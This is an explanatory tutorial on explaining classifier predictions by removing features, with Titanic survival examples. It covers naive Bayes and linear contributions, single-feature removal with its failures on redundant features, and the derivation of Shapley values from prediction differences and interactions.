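# Explaining a classifier's prediction by removing features: prediction differences, the cost of feature subsets, and sampling

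## Explaining one prediction by the contributions of its features

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a number, which is positive if the input raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. One way to find this number is to estimate how the prediction would change if the input's value were unknown. This is often difficult because inputs can carry overlapping information and affect the prediction jointly, and a model with many inputs has a great many combinations of them.

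Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, introduce the idea with a passenger on the Titanic. Three *features* describe her: sex (female), age (adult) and ticket class (third). A *classifier* is a function that takes the values of the features and returns a number, usually a probability, for each possible answer, or *class*. Here the classes are "survived" and "died". The input whose prediction needs explaining is the *instance*, x, and the number the classifier returns for the class of interest is the *class score*, f(x).

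About 32% of the people in the data survived, so the survival score is 32% before any of this passenger's feature values are known. With all three values known, the classifier gives her 67%. A *contribution* is the part of this change assigned to one feature value. Being female raises the score by more than the total increase, travelling third class lowers it, and being an adult lowers it very slightly. If we explained the score for "died" instead, each contribution would keep its size and change its sign, because there are only two possible answers.

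### Contributions in a naive Bayes model

The classifier in this example is a naive Bayes model, and its contributions come almost for free. Two features are *independent* when learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. Naive Bayes assumes that the features are independent among the survivors and also among the dead. Under that assumption, the model starts from the odds of survival for everybody on board and multiplies them by one factor per feature: how common the value is among survivors, divided by how common it is among the dead. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

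log odds of survival = log(prior odds) + the sum over features of log[ P(value | survived) / P(value | died) ]

Each term in the sum on the right is a contribution. Readers can redo the calculation by hand with the counts in Dawson (1995), *The "Unusual Episode" Data Revisited*, which originate in the British Board of Trade's inquiry. The counts cover 2,201 people, of whom 711 survived and 1,490 died.

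| Feature value | Among survivors | Among the dead | Ratio | Contribution (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 344 (48.4%) | 126 (8.5%) | 5.72 | +1.74 |
| Third class | 178 (25.0%) | 528 (35.4%) | 0.71 | −0.35 |
| Adult | 654 (92.0%) | 1,438 (96.5%) | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The prior odds of survival are 711 to 1,490, and their logarithm is −0.74. Adding the three contributions to this gives about +0.61, which is odds of 1.84 to 1, or a 65% chance of survival. The published figure is 67%, perhaps because the software estimated the probabilities slightly differently.

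These contributions are measured in log odds, and on that scale they are constant. Being female multiplies the odds by 5.72, whatever the passenger's other features. The effect in percentage points depends on the starting probability, so the same factor raises a 32% chance to 73% but a 90% chance only to 98%. Anyone comparing contributions from two methods should therefore first check that both use the same scale.

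A later chart of the same kind of model, in Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2018), *Explaining the Predictions of an Arbitrary Prediction Model*, covers an adult man in first class. His sex contributes about −0.6, his age −0.05 and his ticket +1.25, for a predicted chance of roughly 45%. Being an adult contributes the same −0.05 for him as for the woman in third class, because no term in a sum depends on the others.

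### Contributions in a linear model

A linear model is a sum from the start:

f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ

The coefficient βᵢ is the change in the output per unit of feature i. That is a fact about the model in general, and it leaves open what one particular value did for one particular prediction. For that, the value needs something to stand in comparison with. The usual choice is the feature's *expectation*, E[Xᵢ], which is its average over all the values it can take, each weighted by its probability. The contribution of the value xᵢ is then

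φᵢ(x) = βᵢxᵢ − βᵢE[Xᵢ] = βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]),

or the coefficient times the difference between the value and the average value. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, take this quantity from the statistics literature, where it goes by the name of situational importance.

Treating xᵢ as unknown gives the same formula. The expected prediction is then the original sum with βᵢE[Xᵢ] in place of βᵢxᵢ. Subtracting this from the actual prediction cancels all the other terms and leaves βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]). Comparing with the average also makes the result independent of where a scale has its zero. For example, switching a temperature from Celsius to Kelvin changes βᵢxᵢ but not the distance from the average temperature.

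Take the model f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, where both features are uniform on [−1, 1], meaning that every value in that range is equally likely. Both averages are 0. For the instance (1/2, 1/3), the contributions are

- φ₁ = 2 × (1/2 − 0) = +1
- φ₂ = −3 × (1/3 − 0) = −1

The prediction is 1 − 1 + 4 = 4, and the average prediction over all instances is also 4. Both features moved the prediction, but their effects can't be seen from the output alone because they are equal in size and opposite in direction. The contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, which is zero.

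Revealing x₁ raises the expected prediction from 3 to 4 when x₂ is known, and from 4 to 5 when x₂ is unknown. The change is +1 in both cases, because in a linear model a feature's contribution doesn't depend on which other features are already known.

Both examples measure contributions against a reference, which is the overall survival rate in one and the average prediction in the other. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that all such methods need a reference, whether or not their users state it. A different reference gives different contributions for the same model and instance.

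### The model and the world

The contributions above explain why the model gave the passenger a 67% chance of survival, not why she survived. *The "Unusual Episode" and a Second Statistics Course* (Simonoff, 1997) reports that 165 adult women travelled third class and 46.1% of them survived. The naive Bayes model's estimate is therefore about twenty percentage points too high for this group. The model classifies her correctly because she lived, but a classifier with the right rate for her group would have put her chance below one half.

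The error comes from the independence assumption. Ticket class mattered far more for women than for men. Among women, 97.2% of those in first class and 45.9% of those in third survived, compared with 34.4% and 17.3% among men. This is an *interaction*, an effect of two values together that their separate effects do not account for. Simonoff fitted a series of logistic regressions (models that add up terms on the log-odds scale) to the data, and the simplest one he judged adequate has a term for the combination of sex and ticket class. Naive Bayes has no such term, so its contribution for third class is −0.35 for everyone. An explanation that reports −0.35 describes the model accurately, even though the model is wrong.

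A second fault in the model comes from *correlation*. Strictly, the word means that two quantities have a linear relationship, but writing on explanations often uses it more loosely to mean that one feature carries information about another. More than 97% of the Titanic's crew were men, so knowing that someone was in the crew makes it nearly certain that they were male. When naive Bayes is fitted to the same counts, "crew" gets a contribution of about −0.42, which is more negative than the contribution of third class. Yet crew members survived more often than third-class passengers of the same sex (22.3% against 17.3% for men, and 87.0% against 45.9% for women, though only 23 women were in the crew). Naive Bayes counts the low survival of men twice in a crewman's score, once through his sex and once through his job.

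None of this counts against the explanations. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also explain an artificial neural network's prediction for the same passenger, using the general method that their paper is mainly about. The network gives her a lower chance of survival, because third class has a much larger negative contribution in it than in naive Bayes. The explanations differ because the models differ, and a user who compares them learns where to look for the problem. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also let a neural network overfit a data set whose features have no relation to the answer, so that it memorised noise and predicted no better than chance. The method still assigned contributions to the features. These contributions are useless for understanding the data, but they describe the network accurately, which is what Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted from an explanation.

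A good fit to the data would close only part of the gap between model and world. Suppose that a classifier had every survival rate right. Its contribution for third class would still not tell anybody whether a better ticket would have saved this woman. Dawson reports one common account of the deaths in third class, that the steerage cabins lay low in the hull, and on that account the ticket matters largely as a sign of where a person slept. Sarpong and Commey draw the same line: a causal effect concerns what happens when somebody intervenes and sets a feature to a new value, and most attribution methods measure associations, which support causal conclusions only under further assumptions about how the data arose. (The data can be wrong as well. Dawson later added that the official table shows no deaths among first-class children, when in fact there was one.)

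Some recent work studies causes directly. *FADO* (2026) trains a neural network on artificial tables of data to estimate how the outcome would change, on average, under an intervention on each feature. Ranking features by these effects can give a different order from ranking them by their usefulness for prediction. The causal ranking is the relevant one for a scientist who studies the process behind the data, but a doctor deciding whether to rely on a particular classifier still needs an explanation of that classifier. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) uses the labels "true to the model" and "true to the data" for a narrower dispute over whether explanations should follow the model's behaviour on any input or respect the structure of the data.

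### Models that are not sums

Naive Bayes and linear regression are convenient because their predictions can be explained directly from their structure. According to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, this is one of the main reasons naive Bayes is so common in medical diagnosis, where practitioners are reluctant to use machine-learning models even when these perform better. But most models don't simply add up a separate contribution from each feature. In a decision tree, the answer at one branch determines which feature the tree tests next. A neural network passes its inputs through several layers of nonlinear functions, and none of its coefficients belongs to a single feature as βᵢ does in linear regression.

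Researchers have developed separate explanation methods for many of these models, such as procedures that extract rules from neural networks. But a hospital that replaces its classifier with a better one of a different type must then also replace the explanation method, and its staff must learn to read the new output. A general method avoids this because it treats the classifier as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. It also makes it possible to compare explanations across different types of model. In one of the examples from 2010, a decision tree and a random forest (which combines the predictions of many trees by voting) both classify an animal as a bird. The explanation for the decision tree uses only the feathers, while the one for the random forest is spread over the two legs, the feathers, and the absence of teeth and hair.

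A general method cannot use shortcuts that depend on a particular model's structure. It can only change the inputs and observe the output. *Removing* a feature here means computing the prediction as if the feature's value were unknown. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identify 26 explanation methods that use this operation, and trace the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in all but one circumstance.

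An ordinary classifier expects a value for every feature, so "unknown" needs a definition, and there are three main ones:

- If the classifier accepts a special code for missing values, one can enter that code in place of the value.
- One can retrain the classifier without the feature and compare the two predictions, at the cost of a new round of training for every set of features left out.
- One can replace the value with others that the feature might have taken, run the classifier on each, and average the results.

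Averaging over replacement values leaves the original classifier as it is, and for a linear model it gives back exactly the contributions computed above.

Any of these definitions can be used to remove one feature or several at once, and for a model that is not a sum, this choice changes the answer. Suppose a classifier uses only sex and ticket class, and returns the observed survival rate among passengers who match what it knows about a person. If it knows the passenger is a woman, learning that she travelled third class lowers her score from 73.2%, the rate for all women, to 45.9%, a loss of 27 points. If it doesn't know her sex, the same fact lowers the score from 32.3% to 25.2%, a loss of 7 points. Both are correct measures of how third class affected her score, and they differ only because of whether her sex was known. A general method therefore has to specify which features to remove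 together.

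## Removing one feature at a time

The cheapest choice is to remove a single feature while all the others stay known. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances*, turned this into a general explanation method. They define the contribution of feature i as

f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x),

where f₋ᵢ(x) is the class score when the value of feature i is unknown. Later papers refer to the method as EXPLAIN or PredDiff, and researchers adapted it to images in 2017.

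A team in the telecommunications industry independently developed much the same method. Lemaire, Feraud and Voisine (2008), in *Contact personalization using a score understanding method*, applied it to a system for managing customer relationships. Štrumbelj and Kononenko regard the two methods as the same basic approach with differences in detail, since both compare the original prediction with the average prediction when one feature's value is changed.

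### Averaging over replacement values

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko estimate f₋ᵢ(x) by averaging. They put each possible value of the feature into the instance in turn, run the classifier each time, and weight each result by how common the value is:

f₋ᵢ(x) ≈ Σₛ P(Aᵢ = aₛ) · f(x with Aᵢ set to aₛ)

Here Aᵢ is the feature, a₁, a₂, … are its possible values, and P(Aᵢ = aₛ) is the *prior probability* of the value aₛ, meaning the share of all the data that has that value.

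Take the woman in third class on the Titanic again, with the naive Bayes model fitted to Dawson's counts. The model gives her a 64.8% chance of survival. If we change "female" to "male" and leave everything else alone, the chance falls to 15.3%. Women made up 21.4% of the people on board, so the score with her sex unknown is

0.214 × 64.8% + 0.786 × 15.3% = 25.9%,

and being female contributes 64.8 − 25.9 = +38.9 percentage points. For a man with the same age and ticket, being male contributes 15.3 − 25.9 = −10.6 points. The two numbers differ in size because most people on board were men, which puts the average close to the man's score. Weighted by the prior probabilities, they cancel to zero.

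The formula is an approximation because of how it weights the replacement values. By the rules of probability, each value should be weighted by its probability *given the features that are still known*. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko instead use its prior probability, which ignores the other features (*independent replacement*). For a member of the Titanic's crew, the formula therefore gives "female" a weight of 21.4%, even though fewer than 3% of the crew were women. The two sets of weights are equal only when the removed feature is independent of the rest.

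We can check how much this matters for naive Bayes, because deleting a feature's factor from the product is an obvious way to make the model ignore it. Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023), in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*, reproduce a proof, which they credit to the 2008 paper, that averaging and deleting give the same result. But in the proof, the probability of a whole instance is the product of the probabilities of its separate values, which requires the features to be independent in the whole population as well as within each class. The Titanic features are not, and deleting the factor for sex gives the passenger a 24.3% chance, compared with 25.9% from averaging. The gap is small here but could be larger elsewhere.

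A numerical feature such as income can take too many values to try them all. The method splits its range into intervals, uses the midpoint of each interval as the replacement value, and weights it by the share of the data that falls in the interval. Suppose the intervals for age are 0–20, 20–60 and 60–80, and they hold 30%, 60% and 10% of the people. Then the score with age unknown is

0.3 f(age 10) + 0.6 f(age 40) + 0.1 f(age 70).

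Using the midpoint to represent an interval works well if the score changes little within the interval. If a model scores everyone under 5 differently, evaluating it only at the midpoint, 10, misses that difference.

The method needs one *model call* (one evaluation of the classifier on one input) for the original instance and at most one for each replacement value of each feature. With 30 features of ten values each, that is at most 301 calls, and doubling the number of features roughly doubles that total. Some related methods need even fewer calls because they erase an input outright instead of averaging over replacements. Each contribution then takes two calls, according to *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021), whereas the number of calls needed to go through all subsets of n inputs grows like 2ⁿ.

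### Three scales for the difference

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko describe three ways to express the change from f₋ᵢ(x) to f(x):

- The *difference of probabilities* is f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x), as above.
- The *information difference* is log₂ f(x) − log₂ f₋ᵢ(x). It measures by what factor the probability changed, in bits, so one bit is a doubling.
- The *weight of evidence* is log₂ odds(f(x)) − log₂ odds(f₋ᵢ(x)), where odds(p) = p / (1 − p). It measures by what factor the odds changed, so a contribution of +1 doubles the odds and −1 halves them.

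The scales can disagree about which of two changes is the larger:

| Score without the value → with it | Difference of probabilities | Information difference | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 2% | +0.01 | +1.00 | +1.01 |
| 50% → 60% | +0.10 | +0.26 | +0.58 |
| 98% → 99% | +0.01 | +0.01 | +1.01 |

On the probability scale, the move from 50% to 60% is ten times as large as either of the others, but it is the smallest of the three by weight of evidence. Going from 98% to 99% halves the chance of being wrong, which may matter a great deal to a doctor ruling out a disease, yet the difference of probabilities is only 0.01.

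The authors preferred the weight of evidence. One advantage is that it is symmetric. With two classes, a rise from 98% to 99% for one class is a fall from 2% to 1% for the other. The weight of evidence is +1.01 for the first class and −1.01 for the second, so a user gets the same explanation whichever class they ask about. The information difference is +0.01 for one and −1.00 for the other, so the same feature can look negligible or important depending on which class the user asks about. The difference of probabilities is symmetric too, but it makes all changes near 0% and 100% look small, and most of a confident classifier's predictions are in those ranges. Naive Bayes also adds up the contributions of features on the weight of evidence scale, so using this scale for other classifiers gives the kind of explanation that medical users of naive Bayes already had.

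It has a drawback, which is that the odds are infinite at a probability of 1 and their logarithm is undefined at 0. Many classifiers do return exactly 0 or 1. The method therefore adjusts every probability p with the *Laplace correction*,

p → (pN + 1) / (N + n),

where N is the number of training instances and n the number of classes. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary training instance of each class. With many training instances it barely moves a probability like 65%, but it pulls a 1 slightly below 1.

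The correction can strongly affect the weight of evidence when a model is very confident. Suppose a two-class model is certain of its answer, and removing one feature would lower the probability to 50%. After the correction, the odds are N + 1 with the feature and 1 without it, so the weight of evidence is log₂(N + 1). That is 4.09 with 16 training instances, 9.97 with 1,000 and 19.93 with a million, even though the classifier's predictions are the same in all three cases. Comparing weights of evidence between very confident models can therefore mislead if N differs. The software that Robnik-Šikonja (2018) describes in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* lets users set N, which defaults to the size of the training set.

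With logarithms, it also makes a difference whether one averages first or takes the logarithm first. The 2008 method averages probabilities and then converts the average to odds. For the passenger's sex, this gives a weight of evidence of 2.40 bits, against 2.52 if one simply deletes the factor from naive Bayes. Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé average the log odds themselves. In naive Bayes, the contribution then becomes the logarithm of the feature's factor minus the average of that logarithm over all the feature's values, which comes to 2.63 bits for the passenger's sex. (This is also the model's Shapley value on the log-odds scale, a quantity that takes every subset of features into account.)

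They compared this measure with the weight of evidence, computed by deletion, on ten data sets. The Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the features in the same order, averaged between 0.82 and 1.00 depending on the data set, so the choice of measure rarely changes the order much. Some of the agreement may come from their version of naive Bayes, which multiplies the evidence from each feature by a learned weight. Both measures include that weight, and if the weights vary a lot between features, they could determine most of the order on their own.

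In models other than naive Bayes, the same feature value can contribute differently to each instance's prediction, even on the log-odds scale. In one example from Robnik-Šikonja, a random forest gives an adult man in first class a 32% chance of surviving the Titanic. Being male lowers his predicted chance and his first-class ticket raises it, but the ticket helps him less than it helps first-class passengers on average. Robnik-Šikonja's chart shows this man's contributions as thick bars and the averages as thin bars. Positive and negative contributions are averaged separately because they could otherwise cancel out when a value helps some people and harms others.

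### A worked example

Suppose that there are four features, each 0 or 1, and that the class C follows the rule

C = A₁ AND (A₂ = A₃),

so C is 1 if A₁ is 1 and the next two features are equal, and 0 otherwise. A₄ is irrelevant. Assume that the classifier has learned the rule perfectly and that both values of each feature are equally common.

For the instance (1, 0, 0, 1), the classifier returns C = 1 with probability 1. Changing A₁ to 0 makes the rule false, so the score with A₁ unknown is the average of 1 and 0, or 0.5. Changing only A₂ or only A₃ makes the two differ, which also makes the rule false. Changing A₄ doesn't change the prediction. On the probability scale, the contributions are therefore 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

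Weights of evidence depend on the number of training instances, N, which is 16 if there is one for each combination of the four values. The Laplace correction changes the probability of 1 to 17/18, which is odds of 17 to 1, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The weight of evidence is then log₂ 17 − log₂ 1 = 4.09 for each of the first three features and 0 for A₄.

The method identifies the three features that matter and assigns zero to the fourth, even though neither A₂ nor A₃ alone is informative about C. If you know only that A₂ is 0, for example, the chance that C = 1 is still 25%. A method that looked at each feature in isolation would miss both. Removing one feature at a time detects them because the other features keep their actual values, and given those values, each of the three is necessary.

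The sizes of the contributions are harder to interpret. With no feature known, the probability of C = 1 is 0.25, so the three values together raise it by 0.75, but their contributions add up to 1.5. The method credits each feature with everything that would be lost without it. Since all three features are necessary for the same result, the method counts much of that result more than once.

### Explanations when the true rule is known

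Nobody knows the right explanation for real data, so Robnik-Šikonja uses artificial data with a known rule. Under the rule called xor, the class depends on whether the number of 1s among three binary features is odd or even, and a fourth feature is irrelevant. In a perfect model, removing any one of the three relevant features lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, because the other two give no information about the class. Removing the fourth changes nothing, so the contributions are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

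Errors in a model's probabilities carry over to its explanations. For example, naive Bayes is bound to do badly on xor, because each feature value taken separately is as common in one class as in the other. Every factor in the product is therefore close to 1, and the model's prediction stays near the prior whatever the input. Removing a feature changes almost nothing, so the contributions are close to zero.

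Those near-zero contributions are far from the true explanation because the model is far from the true rule. According to Robnik-Šikonja, the experiments in the 2008 paper showed that better models give better explanations, as one would expect if the explanations follow the models.

However, xor is an easy test for this method when the model is good, because every relevant feature is necessary for every instance. Rules in which one feature can substitute for another are a harder test.

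### Duplicated features

The simplest substitute for a feature is a copy of it. Robnik-Šikonja lists redundant features among the method's weaknesses, but a copy's effect on the contributions depends on how the model uses it.

Suppose the Titanic data had a second column recording each person's sex. Naive Bayes treats the two columns as separate evidence and multiplies the odds by 5.72 twice. The second multiplication raises the passenger's chance of survival from 65% to 91%. This double counting comes from the model, as it did for the crew. Deleting either factor lowers the log odds by 2.52 bits, so each column gets the full contribution that sex had before.

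A decision tree needs only one of the columns. Once it has split the passengers by sex, testing the copy adds nothing, so the column it used gets the whole contribution and the other gets zero. Which column it uses may depend only on their order in the file. A linear model might divide the coefficient evenly, giving each column half the contribution. Both explanations again describe their models accurately, but a reader who took the tree's explanation as a statement about the data would conclude that one of two identical columns is useless.

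The problem is more serious when a model uses both copies but needs only one. Suppose a classifier predicts survival if *either* column contains "female". If we remove one column, the other still gives the answer, so the score doesn't change and the removed column's contribution is zero. The same holds for the other column, so the passenger's sex decided the prediction but seems to have had no effect on it. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* points out that if two internal representations in a neural network play the same critical role and one would be enough, erasing them one at a time gives both an importance of zero.

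How often this happens in practice is an open question. Robnik-Šikonja reports that on real problems, removing single features and removing every subset mostly give similar explanations. He infers that few real features are redundant, and that when one of two redundant features is stronger, the learning algorithm picks it and leaves the other out, so the model contains no redundancy. He bases this on experience and gives no figures, and it will hold better for algorithms that select features than for those that use every feature they receive. He sensibly advises running both methods on a sample of instances and, if they agree, using single-feature removal, which takes less computation.

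### When no single change matters

Redundancy can also occur without copied features, as in the worked example above, where all four features are independent. For the instance (0, 0, 1, 0), the rule A₁ AND (A₂ = A₃) is false, so the classifier returns C = 0 with probability 1. A₁ is 0 and A₂ differs from A₃, and either is enough to make the rule false. Changing A₁ to 1 leaves A₂ and A₃ unequal, and changing A₂ or A₃ makes them equal but leaves A₁ at 0. No single change makes the rule true, so every contribution is zero.

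The rule is small enough to list every case. The contributions here are differences of probabilities for the class that the model predicts:

| A₁ | A₂ and A₃ | Predicted C | Contribution of A₁ | Contribution of A₂ | Contribution of A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | different | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 | equal | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | different | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

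The last row covers four of the sixteen possible instances, so the method fails to explain a quarter of them. With no feature known, the probability of C = 0 is 75%. The values in the instance raise it to 100%, but the method doesn't attribute the increase to any feature. Worse, A₁ gets the same zero as the irrelevant A₄, so a user looking at the chart can't distinguish a feature that the model ignores from one whose removal changes nothing because another feature is enough for the same prediction.

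In the second row, the value A₁ = 1 counts against the prediction, because knowing only that value lowers the probability of C = 0 from 75% to 50%. Yet its contribution is zero. No contribution in the table can be negative, because the classifier is already certain and no replacement can raise the score above 1.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko call the approach "myopic" for this reason. Covert and colleagues say more formally that methods of this type measure a feature by a single comparison, between all the features and all but that one, and give no weight to comparisons in which other features are missing too. Those are the comparisons that matter for (0, 0, 1, 0), because the class changes only if A₁ changes together with A₂ or A₃, and one can see that only by removing features in groups.

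## Removing every subset of features

Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate the problem with the expression (1 OR 1), which is 1 if at least one of the two values is 1. Hiding either value leaves the answer at 1, so removing one feature at a time gives both a contribution of zero. Hiding both lowers the chance of a 1 to 75%, because three of the four possible pairs of values give 1.

The redundancy here is in the function, since one value of 1 is enough to make the OR 1, even if the two values are independent in the data. Štrumbelj and Kononenko say that the errors arise when feature values are "conditionally dependent", which is easy to confuse with ordinary correlation. Among the pairs whose OR is 1, if the first value is 0, the second must be 1. Among all pairs, knowing the first value doesn't help predict the second if the two are independent.

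Features can also be correlated in the data without being redundant in the model. A linear model adds a separate term for each feature however strongly the features are correlated, so removing one feature at a time and replacing its value independently of the others gives the usual contributions βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]). Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues (2013) say in *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions* that single-feature removal is effective as long as the model is additive, meaning that its features don't interact. Removing features in groups deals with redundancy in the model but doesn't determine which values should replace the removed ones when the data are correlated.

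In *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values*, Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja (2009) proposed looking at every subset of features and retrained the classifier on each one. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) replaced retraining with averaging and supplied the theory.

### Prediction differences and interactions

Let N be the set of all n features and S any subset of it. The *prediction difference* Δ(S) is the expected class score when only the features in S are known, minus the expected score when none is known:

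Δ(S) = (average of f over all inputs that agree with x on S) − (average of f over all inputs)

To compute the first average, we fix the features in S at their values in the instance and run the classifier on every combination of values for the other features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko weight every combination equally because they don't want to assume in advance that some values matter more, but one can also weight combinations by how common they are. Δ(∅) is 0, since no feature is known. Δ(N) is the difference between the actual prediction, where every feature is known, and the average prediction, and it is the quantity to divide among the features.

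An *interaction* I(S) is the part of Δ(S) that no smaller subset of S accounts for. Its definition is recursive:

I(S) = Δ(S) − the sum of I(W) over all subsets W of S other than S itself, with I(∅) = 0

For a single feature, the interaction is just Δ({i}), since there is nothing to subtract. For a pair, it is Δ({i, j}) − Δ({i}) − Δ({j}). Triples come next, and so on up to N. Each step uses only Δ and the results of earlier steps, so Δ determines every interaction uniquely. A positive interaction means that the features together move the score up by more than their smaller subsets account for, and a negative one means that they move it up by less. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) points out that game theorists had long used the same quantity, which they called Harsanyi dividends.

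The remaining step is to turn interactions into contributions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat all the features in an interaction as equally responsible for it, because it would not exist without any one of them. A feature's contribution is therefore an equal share of every interaction that it takes part in:

φᵢ = the sum of I(W) / |W| over all subsets W that contain i,

where |W| is the number of features in W.

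For (1 OR 1), the expected score is 3/4 when both values are unknown and 1 as soon as either is known. So Δ = 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 for the first value alone, for the second alone and for both together. The interactions are

- I({1}) = 1/4
- I({2}) = 1/4
- I({1, 2}) = 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4

The last one is negative because each value alone can raise the score by 1/4, but both together also raise it by only 1/4. Each value's contribution is its own 1/4 plus half of the −1/4, which makes 1/8. The two contributions add up to 1/4, the rise from 75% to 100%.

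### The instance that single-feature removal could not explain

The same calculation works for the rule C = A₁ AND (A₂ = A₃) at the instance (0, 0, 1, 0), where removing any one feature gave a contribution of zero. The class score, here the probability that C = 1, averages 1/4 over all inputs and is 0 for this instance, so the contributions must sum to −1/4.

| Known features | Expected score | Δ | Interaction |
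|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| A₂ | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| A₃ | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| A₁, A₂ | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| A₁, A₃ | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| A₂, A₃ | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 0 | −1/4 | +1/4 |

The table leaves out A₄ because revealing it never changes the expected score, and so every interaction that includes it is zero. A₁ alone is enough to bring the score down to 0. So are A₂ and A₃ together, because they differ. That accounts for the fall of 1/4 twice, and the interaction of all three features cancels the excess:

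−1/4 − (−1/4 − 1/4) = +1/4

The contributions are then

- φ₁ = −1/4 + (1/4)/3 = −1/6
- φ₂ = (−1/4)/2 + (1/4)/3 = −1/24
- φ₃ = (−1/4)/2 + (1/4)/3 = −1/24
- φ₄ = 0

They add up to −1/4, as they should. A₁ gets four times as much as A₂ or A₃ because it can make the rule false by itself, while A₂ and A₃ can only do so together. The irrelevant feature is now the only one with a contribution of zero. (For the predicted class, C = 0, the signs are reversed.)

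Here are the results for all four cases of the rule, again for the score of C = 1:

| A₁ | A₂ and A₃ | Contribution of A₁ | Contribution of A₂ | Contribution of A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal | +1/3 | +5/24 | +5/24 |
| 1 | different | +1/6 | −5/24 | −5/24 |
| 0 | equal | −1/3 | +1/24 | +1/24 |
| 0 | different | −1/6 | −1/24 | −1/24 |

A₁ now has a positive contribution whenever it is 1 and a negative one whenever it is 0, including in the second row, where single-feature removal gave it a contribution of zero.

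Kononenko and colleagues give an example with five features, each uniform on [0, 1], where the class is 1 if A₁ > 0.5, if A₂ > 0.7, or if a third condition on A₃ holds. For the instance (0.47, 0.82, 0.53, 0.58, 0.59), they report that only A₂ contributes towards class 1, that A₁ and A₃ contribute against it, and that the last two features contribute zero. The paper prints the third condition as A₃ > 0.5, but this is probably a misprint for A₃ < 0.5, because 0.53 would satisfy the printed condition and A₃ would then not contribute against class 1.

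With that correction, the class is 1 for 82.5% of inputs, and the exact contributions are +0.408 for A₂ and −0.117 each for A₁ and A₃. Removing one feature at a time gives +0.7 for A₂ and 0 for the other two, so it misses their evidence against class 1.

### The same numbers as an average over orders

A *coalitional game* is a set of players and, for every subset of them, the amount those players can earn by cooperating. The empty set earns nothing. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed what is now called the *Shapley value*, a way to divide the full group's earnings among its members. The central theorem of the 2010 paper states that if the features are the players and Δ gives the earnings, the equal shares of the interactions are exactly the Shapley value.

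Shapley's division is easiest to understand as an average. Reveal the features one at a time in some order O, and credit each with the change in the expected score at the moment when it is revealed. Then average over all n! orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) · the sum over all orders O of [ Δ(Preᵢ(O) ∪ {i}) − Δ(Preᵢ(O)) ],

where Preᵢ(O) is the set of features that come before i in the order O. For (1 OR 1) there are two orders. Whichever value comes first gets 1/4, and the other gets nothing, so each averages 1/8.

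For the woman in third class on the Titanic, and the classifier that uses only sex and ticket class, averaging over the two orders gives each feature a single contribution. Her ticket class lowers the prediction by 7.1 points when her sex is unknown and by 27.3 points when it is known, so its Shapley value is the average, −17.2 points. Being female raises the prediction by 40.9 points if revealed first and 20.7 if revealed second, for an average of +30.8. The two values add up to +13.6 points, the difference between her prediction of 45.9% and the overall 32.3%.

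Many orders have the same set of features before i, so we can group them:

φᵢ = the sum over all subsets S without i of [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] · [ Δ(S ∪ {i}) − Δ(S) ],

where s is the number of features in S. The weight is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. There are s! ways to arrange the features before i and (n − s − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, out of n! orders in all.

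Averaging over orders gives each feature an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. Δ(S) is the sum of the interactions of all the subsets of S. When we reveal features one by one, an interaction I(W) joins this sum only when the last member of W appears, and we credit all of it to that feature. In a random order, each member of W is equally likely to come last, so each gets I(W)/|W| on average.

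Štrumbelj and Kononenko prove the theorem by counting terms instead. They first solve the recursion, which gives

I(S) = the sum over all W ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |W|) · Δ(W).

They then put this into the equal-share rule and collect every occurrence of Δ(S ∪ {i}). With k = n − s − 1, and C(k, a) for the number of ways to choose a features out of k, its coefficient is

1/(s + 1) − C(k, 1)/(s + 2) + C(k, 2)/(s + 3) − …

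Expanding xˢ(1 − x)ᵏ and integrating from 0 to 1 gives this alternating series. The integral equals s! k! / n!, which is the weight in the subset formula. The terms with Δ(S) work out the same way, with a minus sign.

### The four axioms, applied to predictions

Shapley's division is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or *axioms*. Applied to predictions, they are as follows:

- *Efficiency*: the contributions add up to Δ(N), the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.
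- *Symmetry*: if two features change the expected score equally whenever they join the same subset of other features, their contributions are equal.
- *Dummy*: if revealing a feature never changes the expected score, its contribution is 0.
- *Additivity*: if Δ is the sum of two other games, each contribution is the sum of the contributions in those two games.

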